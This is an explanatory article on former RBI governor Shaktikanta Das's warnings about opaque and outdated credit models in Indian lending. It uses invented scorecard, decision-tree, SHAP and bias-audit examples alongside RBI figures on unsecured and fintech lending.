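# Shaktikanta Das on opaque AI models and model risk in lending

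## Das, the Reserve Bank and how a model decides on a loan

Shaktikanta Das was governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), India's central bank, for the six years to December 2024. The RBI also regulates and supervises banks and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend or invest under RBI rules without being banks. In speeches in 2023 and January 2024, Das warned these lenders against relying too heavily on algorithms whose assumptions go out of date. In *Central banking at crossroads*, Das (2024) added in October that the opacity of AI makes its decisions hard to audit. He used the term "model-based lending" for lending in which a credit model makes or largely determines the decision. A credit model is a system that turns data about an applicant into an estimate or a decision. His remarks fill a few paragraphs across several speeches, and most of his listeners already knew how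 such a model works.

### Das and his office

Das is a career civil servant from the 1980 intake of the Indian Administrative Service, the elite tier of the civil service, according to News On AIR's *Former RBI Governor Shaktikanta Das Appointed Principal Secretary-2 to PM Modi* (2025). He held senior posts in the finance ministry before becoming the RBI's 25th governor. Elets eGov reports that his extended term ended on 10 December 2024, when he handed over to Sanjay Malhotra. On 22 February 2025 the government named Das second principal secretary to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The appointment lasts as long as the prime minister's term unless the government ends it sooner, according to Bhutani's *Shaktikanta Das appointed as second Principal Secretary to PM Narendra Modi* (2025).

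He still held that post on 27 October 2026, when he gave the keynote at a banking conference in Mumbai. Business Standard's *Shaktikanta Das pitches for bigger banks, deeper corporate bond market* (2026) lists the five priorities he set out: larger institutions, corporate bonds, municipal bonds, insurance and pensions. AI was not one of them. His warnings about lending models therefore date from his time as a regulator, and the rules the RBI has drafted since he left are his successors' work.

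A governor's speech isn't binding, but bankers listen because the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can follow it with rules that are. According to the RBI's *Annual Report*, its Department of Regulation covers commercial banks, co-operative banks, NBFCs and credit information companies (also called credit bureaus), which keep records of borrowers' repayments. Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*, listed one year's rule-making, which gives examples of what the RBI can demand. The rules covered how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, how much it must set aside for expected losses, what dividends it may pay and how it may deal with related parties. If the RBI thinks some kind of lending has become riskier than lenders admit, it can make that lending more expensive for them.

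Much digital lending runs through fintechs, technology firms that find and process borrowers on a lender's behalf. Malhotra (2026) acknowledged in *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* that many of these firms may fall outside prudential regulation, so the RBI reaches them through the lender. M. Rajeshwar Rao, speaking as a deputy governor, said in *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* (Rao, 2025) that accountability "ultimately rests with the regulated entity" whatever the arrangement, which means an NBFC is still accountable for its choice of borrowers when a fintech's model selects them.

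### Why Indian lenders want models

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much and at what price. Traditionally, a loan officer decided by reading a file on the applicant's past loans, accounts and collateral. That works badly in India for two reasons. The first is cost, since reading a file takes about as long for a loan of ₹20,000 as for one a hundred times larger, and the small loan earns far less. The second is that most people have no file. Rao said only about 25% of Indian adults had formal access to institutional credit, and spoke of millions of "credit invisibles", people who have never borrowed from a formal lender and so have no repayment record.

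Once built, a model can score an additional applicant for almost nothing. It can also use evidence that a loan officer would struggle to read in bulk, such as bank transactions, utility payments, sales-tax filings and phone-use records, known in the trade as alternative data. Malhotra argued that lenders could use models trained on this data to reach gig workers and small firms without formal books "at a fraction of the marginal cost per loan". The state has built some of the infrastructure for this. The Account Aggregator framework lets people consent to share their financial records with a lender, and the Unified Lending Interface, which is still expanding, connects lenders to land records, tax data and satellite data.

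A month after making the case for inclusion, Malhotra complained that too much of the industry's effort goes to customers who already have bank accounts and are "already visible to a credit bureau", because they are more profitable. So the inclusion argument describes how models could help lenders reach new borrowers, more than how lenders mostly use them now.

### How many lenders use AI

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) gives the RBI's latest count of financial institutions using or developing AI. The RBI set up the committee to propose a framework for responsible AI in finance. Between February and May 2025, RBI supervisors surveyed 612 institutions holding close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, about 21%, were using or developing AI. The figure was 27% among the 171 non-banking financial companies (NBFCs) in the sample, and the smallest urban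 co-operative banks reported no use.

These figures look low compared with others, such as the earlier RBI surveys Rao cited, in which more than three-quarters of banks had AI chatbots. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in which institutions were surveyed. A count of institutions gives a tiny co-operative the same weight as a national bank, and small co-operatives and NBFCs pulled the 2025 figure down. The share of loans that involve AI could therefore be much higher than 21%.

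The institutions surveyed reported 583 AI applications, some live and some still in development. Customer support made up 15.6% of these, credit underwriting 13.7%, sales and marketing 11.8% and cybersecurity 10.6%. The underwriting share is about 80 applications, so at most 13% of the institutions had AI for underwriting, live or in development, and fewer if some had more than one such application. Most respondents relied on simple rule-based systems or moderately complex machine learning, which they found easier to control and explain.

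The committee grouped underwriting with chatbots and marketing as functions that typically carry lower risk, although the first chapter of its own report lists credit approvals among "high-stakes applications". The first chapter is right, because a bad credit decision can deny a family a loan or lose the lender money, which is more serious than the time wasted by a bad chatbot answer.

Kelkar (2026), in *Tech edge*, described state-owned banks rapidly deploying AI in customer onboarding and business underwriting. Four months later, Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reported that deployment "drops off sharply" for high-consequence decisions. Both reports can be true if banks use AI to prepare credit files but leave the lending decision to staff.

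These figures all count AI, but a lender can use models to make loans without using AI. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet, if the lender enters inputs such as credit score and collateral value and uses the result to set a loan's price. Das's worry about ageing assumptions applies to that spreadsheet as much as to a neural network.

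### One application, from data to decision

This example and its numbers are invented. Ravi and Meera each apply for a small personal loan through a phone app that a fintech runs for an NBFC. The app checks their identities and asks for consent to fetch their records. A credit information company returns each applicant's history of loans and repayments, along with recent enquiries, which are checks lenders made because of a new application. Bank statements show whether a salary arrives every month.

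The NBFC's software then reduces all this to three yes-or-no facts and adds up points on a scorecard. A positive number means more risk.

| | Meera | Ravi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Stable salary | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Three or more recent loan enquiries | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Missed payment on record | 0 | +0.8 |
| Total | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Probability of default | 3.6% | 7.6% |

The last row is the number the lender wants: the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period, usually a year. To get it from the total, the software applies the logistic formula:

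probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero would mean a 50% chance of default, and totals well below zero mean small chances. Adding points to the total multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment), so Ravi's 0.8 points for a missed payment multiply his odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A missed payment multiplies every applicant's odds by the same amount, whatever else is in the file.

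To set the points, an analyst takes several years of past loans whose outcomes the lender already knows, and a fitting program searches for the starting value and weights that make those outcomes most probable. This method, logistic regression, has been the standard in credit scoring for decades. The weights summarise how earlier borrowers behaved and contain no information about Ravi.

To turn the probability into a decision, the lender needs a cutoff, which is a business choice. Suppose it earns ₹6 on every ₹100 it lends to someone who repays, and loses ₹94 on every ₹100 it lends to someone who defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit per ₹100 is 6 × (1 − p) − 94 × p, which simplifies to 6 − 100p. This is zero when p is 6%, so the NBFC sets its cutoff there. Lending to Meera should earn about ₹2.40 per ₹100 on average, so she receives a sanction letter, the lender's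 written offer stating the amount, interest rate and terms. Lending to Ravi should lose about ₹1.60 per ₹100, so the NBFC refuses him.

Ravi can find out why from the scorecard. His file matches Meera's except for the missed payment, which adds 0.8 to his total. More usefully, the card shows that with fewer recent enquiries his total would be −3.1 and his probability of default 4.3%, which is under the cutoff even with the missed payment. Anyone with the card and a calculator can check this, including an auditor or a judge. The draft Reserve Bank of India guidance defines explainability as a model's capacity to express, in an understandable way, the important factors behind its results, and this scorecard is about as explainable as a model can be.

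### The same application in a forest of trees

Now suppose the NBFC replaces the card with an ensemble of decision trees, a common kind of machine-learning model for such data. A single tree is a short chain of questions. Has the applicant missed a payment? If so, was it in the past six months? If so, is the average bank balance under ₹5,000? Each route through the questions ends in a small number, perhaps +0.03 or −0.01. One tree predicts poorly, so in the most popular version the training program builds hundreds in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The software runs Ravi's file through all the trees, adds up their numbers and puts the total through the same logistic formula.

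Trees are more accurate than the scorecard. On the scorecard, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 0.8, which is crude. A missed payment last month by someone with an empty account is probably a worse sign than one four years ago followed by a dozen loans repaid on time. Trees find such combinations without an analyst specifying them, and hundreds of variables produce far more combinations than an analyst could list.

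The lender can no longer give Ravi a simple reason for its decision. His missed payment now appears in, say, 140 of 400 trees, combined with different questions in each. Its effect on his total depends on his balance, his age, his employer and whatever other information those trees use. For another applicant, the same missed payment might count three times as much, or almost nothing. The engineers could print every tree for Ravi, hiding nothing, and he still would not find a single line, such as "missed payment: +0.8", that gives its effect.

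Das and others use "opacity" to mean this difficulty of seeing how a model reached its output. It can come from the model's complexity or from a vendor's refusal to disclose the model. Rao drew the same contrast between traditional models "built on clear rules" and the dense algorithms that bankers call black boxes. Rao added that AI models evolve with the data they consume. In credit, though, a lender usually trains an ensemble of this kind once and leaves it fixed until somebody retrains it. Between retrainings, it gives the same file the same score every time, as the card does.

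### Model risk

The scorecard is not necessarily safer than the trees. Ravi can read its reason for refusing him, but the reason may be a bad one. Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong, misused or no longer suited to conditions. The draft Reserve Bank of India guidance lists these same three sources, and the scorecard is open to all of them.

Errors include bad data, faulty assumptions and arithmetic mistakes. If the analyst had used a faulty sample and the true weight for a missed payment were 0.3, Ravi's probability of default would be 4.7% and the lender should have approved his loan. The scorecard could also be right but Ravi's record wrong, because another lender reported a late payment as missed. The standard defence against such errors is validation, in which people who did not build, own or use the model test it.

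A model with no errors can still be misused. Say the NBFC built its card from salaried borrowers in large cities, then starts using it to score delivery riders because it wants to grow. Riders have no monthly salary, so they don't get the 0.4 reduction. The card still gives each rider a probability to one decimal place, even though the lender has no evidence of whether riders are riskier, because hardly any of its past borrowers were riders.

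A model can become less accurate as it ages, even if nobody made a mistake. The guidance calls this a "time-suitability" problem. The analyst fitted the starting value of −3.5 to borrowers in particular years, with the interest rates, jobs and competing offers of credit of that time. If defaults then rise across the board, a total of −3.3 will mean a chance of default higher than 3.6%, but the lender will keep approving people like Meera at a price based on 3.6%. The lender can correct this by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting it until its predicted default rates match those the lender now observes. But a loan takes months to go bad, and until enough of them have, the lender will see little evidence in its own figures that the model needs recalibrating.

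## How lending models fail when conditions change

Das gave his first and most specific warning about ageing models in *Winning in uncertain times* (2023), a speech to the FIBAC banking conference in Mumbai on 22 November. The last of the four precautions he listed for lenders concerned models. Banks and NBFCs, he said, "need to be careful in relying solely on pre-set algorithms". The rest of that sentence is garbled in the published text, but it concerns the models' assumptions. He wanted models "tested and re-tested periodically", and said lenders might have to recalibrate them as the financial system changed and fresh information came in. He also told lenders to watch for "undue risk build up in the system due to information gaps", which could dilute underwriting standards.

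The passage is five sentences long and does not mention AI. Das objected to relying "solely" on algorithms, which would still allow extensive use of them, and he introduced the four precautions by saying there might be no "immediate cause for worry".

Das did not say which information gaps he meant. Deputy governor Swaminathan J was a little more specific in a May 2024 speech to NBFCs, which the Reserve Bank of India published. He said rule-based credit engines are only as good as their data and criteria, and that relying too much on historical data can lead to errors when markets are changing.

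### Sanction letters without diligence

Das returned to the subject on 11 January 2024, seven weeks after FIBAC, at a banking summit run by the newspaper Mint. He discussed lending models in the interview that followed his prepared address, and the edited transcript is the Reserve Bank of India's *Governor's interaction during Mint BFSI Summit & Awards 2024* (2024). In the address itself, *Turnaround of the Indian Banking System* (Das, 2024), the only models he mentions are those the RBI uses to supervise banks.

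When asked about unsecured loans (those without collateral, such as personal loans and credit cards), Das said the figures were "not particularly alarming", but he was bothered by exuberance and a fear of missing out. He said every lender has a limited capacity to examine applications, and some had "models which automatically generate sanction letters". RBI supervisors had found that banks and certain NBFCs lacked the capacity for due diligence that their loan growth required.

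Even an accurate model with current assumptions can let a lender grow faster than its capacity to verify incomes or chase late payers. A loan officer who can read twenty files a day limits how fast a lender can grow. A model removes that limit, but the lender's capacity for the other work still grows only as fast as it hires.

Later in the interview Das turned to stale models. "The ground realities keep on changing," he said, and lenders had to ask whether a model was "falling behind the curve". He expected their boards to look for the risks and "possible gaps" in their algorithm-based lending, "which can lead to a potential crisis". He seems to have meant that unexamined gaps could lead to a crisis. Anup Roy's news report shortened this to a claim that model-based lending itself can "lead to a potential crisis", and added artificial intelligence, which does not appear in the RBI's transcript.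 Mint's own write-up had Das saying that model-based lending "led to the surge in unsecured loans", but in the transcript he blamed the surge on lenders' exuberance and mentioned models as one way they handled the volume.

### How a model that worked last year goes wrong

Das did not spell out the mechanism, but an invented lender can illustrate it. The lender makes loans of ₹100,000. It earns ₹8,000 on each one that the borrower repays and loses ₹80,000 on each default. An analyst fitted its model to several good years, and the model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default. The expected profit per loan is:

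0.96 × ₹8,000 − 0.04 × ₹80,000 = ₹4,480

Then employers start cutting jobs, and the true default rate rises to 10%:

0.90 × ₹8,000 − 0.10 × ₹80,000 = −₹800

The lender breaks even when the default rate is 8,000 / 88,000, or about 9.1%. The actual rate is now higher, so the lender loses money on the average loan, but the model still predicts 4%. This is because new applicants have the same salaries and repayment records as last year's, and the model has no input for their risk of losing their jobs next spring. The lender therefore still forecasts a profit of ₹4,480 a loan, which seems to justify making more loans.

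A scorecard like the one that refused Ravi is easy to recalibrate. A 4% chance of default corresponds to a total of about −3.18 and a 10% chance to about −2.20, so the analyst adds 0.98 to the starting value. This multiplies every applicant's estimated odds of default by about 2.7 and leaves their ranking unchanged. An applicant whom the old card put at 3.6% is now at the break-even point, so the lender should refuse anyone riskier, including many it would have approved a month earlier.

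Recalibration of this kind works only if the ranking still holds, and Indian data suggest that it often does. For its June 2026 stability report, the Reserve Bank of India collected figures from ten large banks on the share of personal loans that had defaulted within a year. It grouped borrowers into tiers by their credit bureau score:

| Borrower tier | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
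|---|---|---|---|
| Super prime (best scores) | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| Prime plus | 0.27% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
| Prime | 0.58% | 0.51% | 0.41% |
| Near prime | 0.78% | 0.86% | 0.55% |
| Sub-prime (worst scores) | 1.85% | 3.58% | 1.01% |

The tiers stay in the same order throughout, but the sub-prime default rate nearly doubled in six months and then fell by more than two-thirds in the next six. If a lender had kept using the December 2024 rate as its sub-prime prediction, that prediction would have been far too low after six months and far too high after a year. Banks make very few sub-prime personal loans, so some of this swing may be noise.

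Sometimes the ranking fails too. Three recent loan enquiries might once have been a sign of desperation, but they mean less when apps make it normal to compare offers. The analyst then has to refit the weights on newer loans, because changing the starting value won't correct the ranking.

### Why the lender finds out late

Growth can hide the problem for a long time. Suppose another invented lender makes 1,000 loans in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third. One in ten of its borrowers will default, always in the year after taking the loan. By the end of the third year, 100 loans from the first year and 200 from the second have gone bad. That is 300 out of 7,000, or 4.3%, which seems to confirm a model that predicted 4%. If the lender then stops lending, another 400 loans go bad during the fourth year and the figure reaches 10%, although its decisions were no worse in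 the third year than in the first. (To keep the sums simple, the example leaves repaid loans in the total.)

A lender can avoid this by following each year's loans separately, as the RBI does for its one-year default rates, but it still has to wait for the year to pass.

The model may also be missing some of the applicant's debts, which is probably part of what Das meant by information gaps. Suppose Meera takes loans from three apps in one week. Lenders send their records to the credit bureaus in batches, so the second and third lenders may see only her enquiries and not the first loan. Each model then scores her as if she were taking one new loan, when she is about to have three. Money she owes to relatives or to an illegal lending app won't appear in the records at all.

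Lenders that use similar data can make the same mistakes at the same time. If most of them buy records from the same few bureaus and fit their models to the same good years, they will tend to approve the same people and underestimate the same risks. When conditions worsen, they all reduce lending at once, and borrowers who were using new loans to repay old ones cannot find another lender. Das did not make this argument at FIBAC, though he did speak of risk building up "in the system". He warned separately that NBFCs borrow heavily from banks, often from several at once. An NBFC's bad model can therefore cost banks money even if their own models are sound.

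### The Reserve Bank makes the loans dearer

Six days before the FIBAC speech, the RBI raised the risk weights on the loans Das was worried about. A risk weight sets how much of a loan counts in calculating a bank's required capital. If a bank must hold capital equal to 9% of its risk-weighted loans, a ₹100 loan requires ₹9 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and ₹11.25 at 125%. Capital is shareholders' money, which is an expensive way to fund loans, so a higher risk weight makes a loan less profitable.

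The Reserve Bank of India's circular *Regulatory measures towards consumer credit and bank credit to NBFCs* (2023) raised the risk weight on most consumer credit from 100% to 125%, for existing loans as well as new ones. It also raised the weight on banks' credit card balances from 125% to 150%, and on bank loans to many NBFCs by 25 percentage points. The RBI left out housing, education, vehicle and gold loans, and microfinance loans by NBFCs. It told lenders' boards to set limits on every kind of unsecured consumer credit by the end of February 2024. The rating agency ICRA estimated that the new weights on consumer credit would reduce banks' capital position by 0.80 to 0.85 percentage points.

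The circular gives fast growth and NBFCs' dependence on bank borrowing as its reasons and does not mention models. The higher risk weight applies to a personal loan whether an algorithm or a branch manager approved it. It limits the damage from a bad model but gives the lender no particular reason to fix the model.

Das said in June 2024 that annual credit growth had slowed from about 30% to about 23%, though press reports differ on which kind of credit he meant. WebJosh's *Business growth must never be at the cost of unacceptable risks* quotes him as saying "unsecured loans", while Editorji's *RBI actions on unsecured lending averts potential crisis* applies the same figures to credit cards. Both report that growth in bank lending to NBFCs fell from about 29% to 18%. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exposures of Scheduled Commercial Banks (SCBs) to Non-Banking Financial Companies (NBFCs)* (2025)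 restored the old risk weights on that lending in February 2025.

Some of the borrowing seems to have moved elsewhere. The RBI's June 2026 report puts growth in gold loans, which the circular had exempted, at 42.4% a year since March 2024. Part of that growth comes from a steep rise in the gold price. Growth in retail credit as a whole has since picked up again. *India's 10 Million Microfinance Exits Test the Credit Boom* (Gupta, 2026) reports that banks' personal loans grew 17.3% in the year to September 2026, against 11.5% a year earlier. In RBI statistics, personal loans include housing and vehicle loans, so this figure isn't comparable with Das's 30%.

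### Bad models or too much lending?

The losses that followed were modest for banks. In its June 2025 stability report, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) put bad loans at 1.8% of unsecured retail lending, against 1.2% for all retail lending. By March 2026 the unsecured figure was 1.7%. These ratios somewhat understate banks' losses because written-off loans no longer count as bad, and the RBI said write-offs were a key reason the unsecured figure had stayed down. New bad loans are more revealing. Unsecured lending was about a quarter of banks' retail loans in March 2025, but it produced 53.1% of the retail loans that newly went bad, according to The Week's *Majority of retail slippages from unsecured loans pvt banks lead RBI report* (2025).

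Microfinance, or small loans to poor households, did worse. Across the sector, the share of loans between 31 and 180 days overdue rose from 4.3% in September 2024 to 6.2% six months later. At NBFCs, which hold more than half of these loans, the share had fallen to 1.8% by March 2026. Part of that recovery came from lenders dropping customers. Gupta counts more than 10 million borrowers leaving microfinance over nine months, and no official data show where they went for credit.

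These RBI figures give only the outcomes, so they don't show whether the models failed. A model has failed if, for example, it predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 10% did. If the lender knew the risk was 10% and lent anyway because its rivals were doing so, that is ordinary over-lending, and a perfect model would not have prevented it. To tell which happened, one would have to compare each model's predictions for a batch of loans with how many of those borrowers defaulted.

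The indirect evidence points mostly to over-lending. In June 2024 Das said the RBI had seen diluted underwriting standards, poor appraisal and a mentality to "join the bandwagon", according to NDTV's *Acted On Unsecured Loans To Avert Bigger Problems*. A month later, Das (2024), in *Current issues in the Indian banking and financial sector*, complained that some lenders had set "very high ceilings" on unsecured loans even where they already had a lot of them. Boards set those ceilings. The RBI also found that around 10% of people taking a personal loan under ₹50,000 already had an overdue one. Credit reports are meant to show overdue loans, so in many of these cases the lender probably could have known and lent anyway. Microfinance, where the stress was sharpest, is a poor example of lending by algorithm because it has traditionally relied on field staff who visit borrowers in groups.

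The best evidence for Das's worry about models comes from fintech lenders, which operate mainly through apps and rely heavily on automated decisions. By March 2026 they had 56.8% of the market for personal loans under ₹50,000. Their lending in that segment had grown 41.6%, about twice as fast as the segment as a whole, and the RBI reported rising delinquencies, at 6.4%. That rate may include loans that are less overdue than those counted in the banks' 1.7%, so the two aren't directly comparable. But growth this fast should have lowered the delinquency rate, as it did for the invented lender that kept doubling, and instead the rate rose. Some of the rise could reflect riskier customers, since about half of these firms' unsecured loans went to people under 35, but outdated models would also be expected to cause a rise.

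## Why opaque models are hard to audit and can be biased

In a speech at a central banking conference in New Delhi on 14 October 2024, Das said that "AI's opacity makes it difficult to audit or interpret the algorithms which drive decisions" and that this "could potentially lead to unpredictable consequences in the markets".

Das did not say whose decisions he meant. The two sentences follow warnings about dependence on a few technology suppliers and about cyberattacks, and the passage does not mention loans. The Hindu's *RBI Governor warns against financial stability risks from growing use of AI* (2024) says the algorithms drive "lender's decisions", but that is the newspaper's paraphrase. It is a fair guess that he meant lenders, since he went on to tell banks to guard against these risks, though "in the markets" fits trading at least as well.

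Das had linked AI to lending more clearly seven weeks earlier, in Bengaluru. In *Digital public infrastructure and emerging technologies*, Das (2024) listed credit modelling among the financial sector's uses of AI and said institutions must be able to explain "why certain results are produced". He asked for "careful adoption" of AI in critical decisions such as loan sanctioning. He said AI could assist, but lenders had to understand their models and ensure accountability for the outcomes. He also wanted them to check their training data for possible bias.

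Das made his strongest statement on bias when discussing the RBI's own data analysis, not lending. In *Inaugural address*, Das (2024) told the RBI's Statistics Day conference in June that "biases in algorithms need to be eliminated". Business Today's *‘Be watchful’*, a report on his FIBAC speech, also mentions bias, but the reporter raises it as a further issue beyond those Das had highlighted.

### Complexity, secrecy and unpredictability

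The NBFC that replaced its scorecard with 400 decision trees can show an auditor every tree, but the model is still opaque because the reason for refusing Ravi is spread across many of them.

A vendor's secrecy causes a different problem. Even if the model is a simple scorecard, neither the lender nor the auditor can check the points if the vendor won't reveal them. A contract can fix this. Malhotra told banks in August 2026 that their outsourcing agreements must include a right to audit, a right to explanation and a credible exit plan. But if the model turns out to combine 400 decision trees, the auditor will still find it hard to understand.

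Das's second sentence moves from opacity to unpredictability, but an opaque model isn't necessarily unpredictable. A fixed set of trees always gives the same score for the same inputs. It is still hard to predict how the trees will score an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, because the route through a tree may end in a number fitted to a handful of borrowers. Rao (2024), in *FIs Would Need Governance Structures To Oversee Lifecycle Of AI Systems*, attributed much of the difficulty of auditing AI to models that alter themselves as they learn. Each change leaves the auditor with a new model to examine. Malhotra has since described a mechanism that fits Das's words about markets. If many institutions use similar trading models, the models may all buy or sell at once when markets are under stress.

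### Getting a reason out of 400 trees

SHAP is the usual way to explain a complex model's decision. It divides a score among the factors that produced it, using a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out a team's winnings. The software alters parts of the applicant's file and records how the score changes, without reading the model's decision trees.

In an invented example, Ravi has a missed payment and a low bank balance. The software compares him with an approved applicant who has neither, and scores the two mixed files in between:

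| File | Total | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| Missed payment only | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Low balance only | −3.1 | 4.3% |
| Both (Ravi) | −2.3 | 9.1% |

The gap to explain is 1.0. If the software adds the missed payment first, the missed payment contributes 0.3 and the low balance contributes 0.7. If it adds the low balance first, the low balance contributes 0.2 and the missed payment contributes 0.8. SHAP averages the two orders, so the missed payment gets 0.55 and the low balance gets 0.45, which add up to 1.0. The lender can now tell Ravi that the missed payment was the main reason.

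The shares of 0.55 and 0.45 don't show that Ravi only needs to fix one of the two problems. With the lender's cutoff at 6%, he would have got the loan with either problem alone.

The answer also depends on which approved applicant the lender uses for comparison. If that applicant had a low balance too, the gap would be 0.8 and the missed payment would account for all of it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes more generally that shares can add up exactly without showing that the lender chose an appropriate comparison group.

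Two factors give only four files to score. An exact calculation with 30 factors needs about 537 million combinations for each factor, so the software usually estimates the shares from samples.

### How reliable the reasons are

Because of sampling, two runs can give different reasons for the same refusal. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They kept the trained model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time comparing the applicant with a new random sample of 100 past records. With a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers described by ten factors, the top factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%.

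Those numbers are bad for a lender that wants to tell people why it refused them, but they come from an unfavourable case. On a smaller German credit dataset, the usual top factor kept its place in about 96% of runs, against 70% on Give Me Some Credit. The neural network was also the least stable of the five model types when the researchers compared the top three factors. Lenders that use tree-based models can instead use Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the structure of the trees to calculate the shares quickly. If the lender also keeps its comparison records fixed, it should get the same answer every time.

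A repeatable answer can still be misleading. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random samples with a compressed summary of the data, the results were much more consistent across runs. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three factors differed substantially from those calculated with the full data.

Retraining can change the reasons too. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. The models were almost equally accurate. Credit limit was the most important factor in 96 of them, but one factor in the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These ranks cover all accounts together, and the reasons for one person's refusal may well be less stable. Still,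 the result suggests a lender can trust the first reason on its list more than the minor ones.

To check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, an auditor has to choose a test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Ravi's case shows how tests can conflict. He was refused because the model put his probability of default at 9.1%. Suppose the explanation is his missed payment. One test removes the missed payment from his file, and the probability falls to 4.3%, so the explanation passes. Another keeps the missed payment and makes everything else normal. The probability is then only 4.7%, so the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the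 explanation is for, and they apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal.

In *AI in finance*, deputy governor Swaminathan (2026) said that customers need an understandable reason, managers need to know the model's assumptions and limits, and supervisors need confidence that the model is robust and auditable. SHAP can help provide the customer's reason, but supervisors can't use it to check whether the model predicts missed payments correctly.

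### How bias gets into a credit model

One source of bias is the lender's past decisions. If a lender trains a model to imitate its loan officers, the model will reproduce their prejudices. Most credit models predict repayment instead, but the officers' decisions also affect repayment. For example, if they charged one community higher interest, its members had larger instalments to pay and probably defaulted more often, so a model trained on those loans will rate the community as riskier. Sankar (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warned as an RBI deputy governor that models trained on biased history could perpetuate or even amplify discrimination in credit profiling.

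Deleting religion and caste from the data doesn't prevent bias, because other facts act as proxies for them. Many Indian neighbourhoods are segregated, so a PIN code (India's postcode) partly reveals who lives there. Tree-based models can combine it with an applicant's language, employer and phone model, and the combination may identify a community better than any of these would alone. SHAP would list "PIN code" and "phone model" as factors without showing that they were proxies for caste. But banning PIN codes could also remove legitimate information, such as the closure of a local factory.

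Missing data is the hardest source of bias to correct, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its officers have always turned street vendors away, the training data contain almost no vendors, and the model scores them by their resemblance to other people without payslips. The model then rejects them, so next year's data have the same gap. In *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*, another speech by a deputy governor, Murmu (2026) warned lenders against treating "we don't know" as "we know it's bad".

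The lender could check whether its model overestimates the risk of the people it rejects by approving a small random sample of them. On the original scorecard, a loan to Ravi had an expected loss of ₹1.60 per ₹100. If the lender made 1,000 loans of ₹20,000 to people like him, it would expect to lose about ₹320,000 if the model was right, and less if the model had overestimated their risk. That seems a reasonable price for evidence that is hard to get any other way.

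### An audit from outside the model

Sankar said opacity would make bias difficult to identify. That is true for an auditor who tries to read the model, but an auditor can also look for bias by counting the model's decisions, without examining how it works.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two communities and approves 700 from group A and 500 from group B. Dividing group B's 50% approval rate by group A's 70% gives 0.71. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) call this a disparate-impact ratio in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. It is below 0.8, a common warning level in US employment law, and with this many applicants the gap is far too large to be chance. The auditor needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, so this audit is possible even if the model has 400 trees or the vendor is secretive, but not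 if the lender doesn't record applicants' communities.

The ratio doesn't prove that the lender was unfair. The same decisions might break down like this:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low existing debt | 640 of 800 | 320 of 400 |
| High existing debt | 60 of 200 | 180 of 600 |
| All applicants | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

In both groups, the lender approved 80% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts. The whole gap in approval rates comes from group B having more people with high debts. That might clear the lender of discrimination. But if group B owes more because banks used to refuse its members and moneylenders charged them more, then using debt as a factor prolongs the effects of that earlier discrimination.

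The auditor can run two more tests without seeing inside the model. The first compares predicted defaults with actual ones. Suppose the model gave some approved borrowers a 5% chance of default. If 5% of those in group A defaulted but only 3% of those in group B did, the model is overstating group B's risk, and the lender is probably refusing some group B applicants who deserve loans. The second test is to submit the same file twice, changing only the PIN code, to see whether the decision changes.

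Tests that compare approval counts are least reliable for small groups, and Murmu noted that a model can perform well overall and still fail a small, vulnerable group. With 20 applicants in each group, 14 approvals against 10 would also give a ratio of 0.71, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kanziga and colleagues note that the tests can also conflict, citing a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova. If one group defaults more often, a model whose probabilities are accurate for both groups will generally refuse more of that group's good payers. Calculation can't settle which kind of equality matters, so the auditor has to decide.

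### The case for lending by machine learning

Malhotra used his August 2026 speech to urge banks to adopt AI, which he said the RBI sees as "a capability to be responsibly harnessed". His main argument was that models can use alternative data to reach people without a credit history. That changes what an opaque model should be compared with, because a gig worker's alternative is often no formal loan rather than a fair hearing from a loan officer. Officers have prejudices too, and an auditor can't reliably test one for bias by presenting the same file twice with different PIN codes.

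Malhotra also put two of Das's concerns more sharply. He said that if an AI system recommends against lending to a small business, the borrower and the regulator "are entitled to know why". He also warned that models trained on past lending may perpetuate biases against certain places, occupations and communities.

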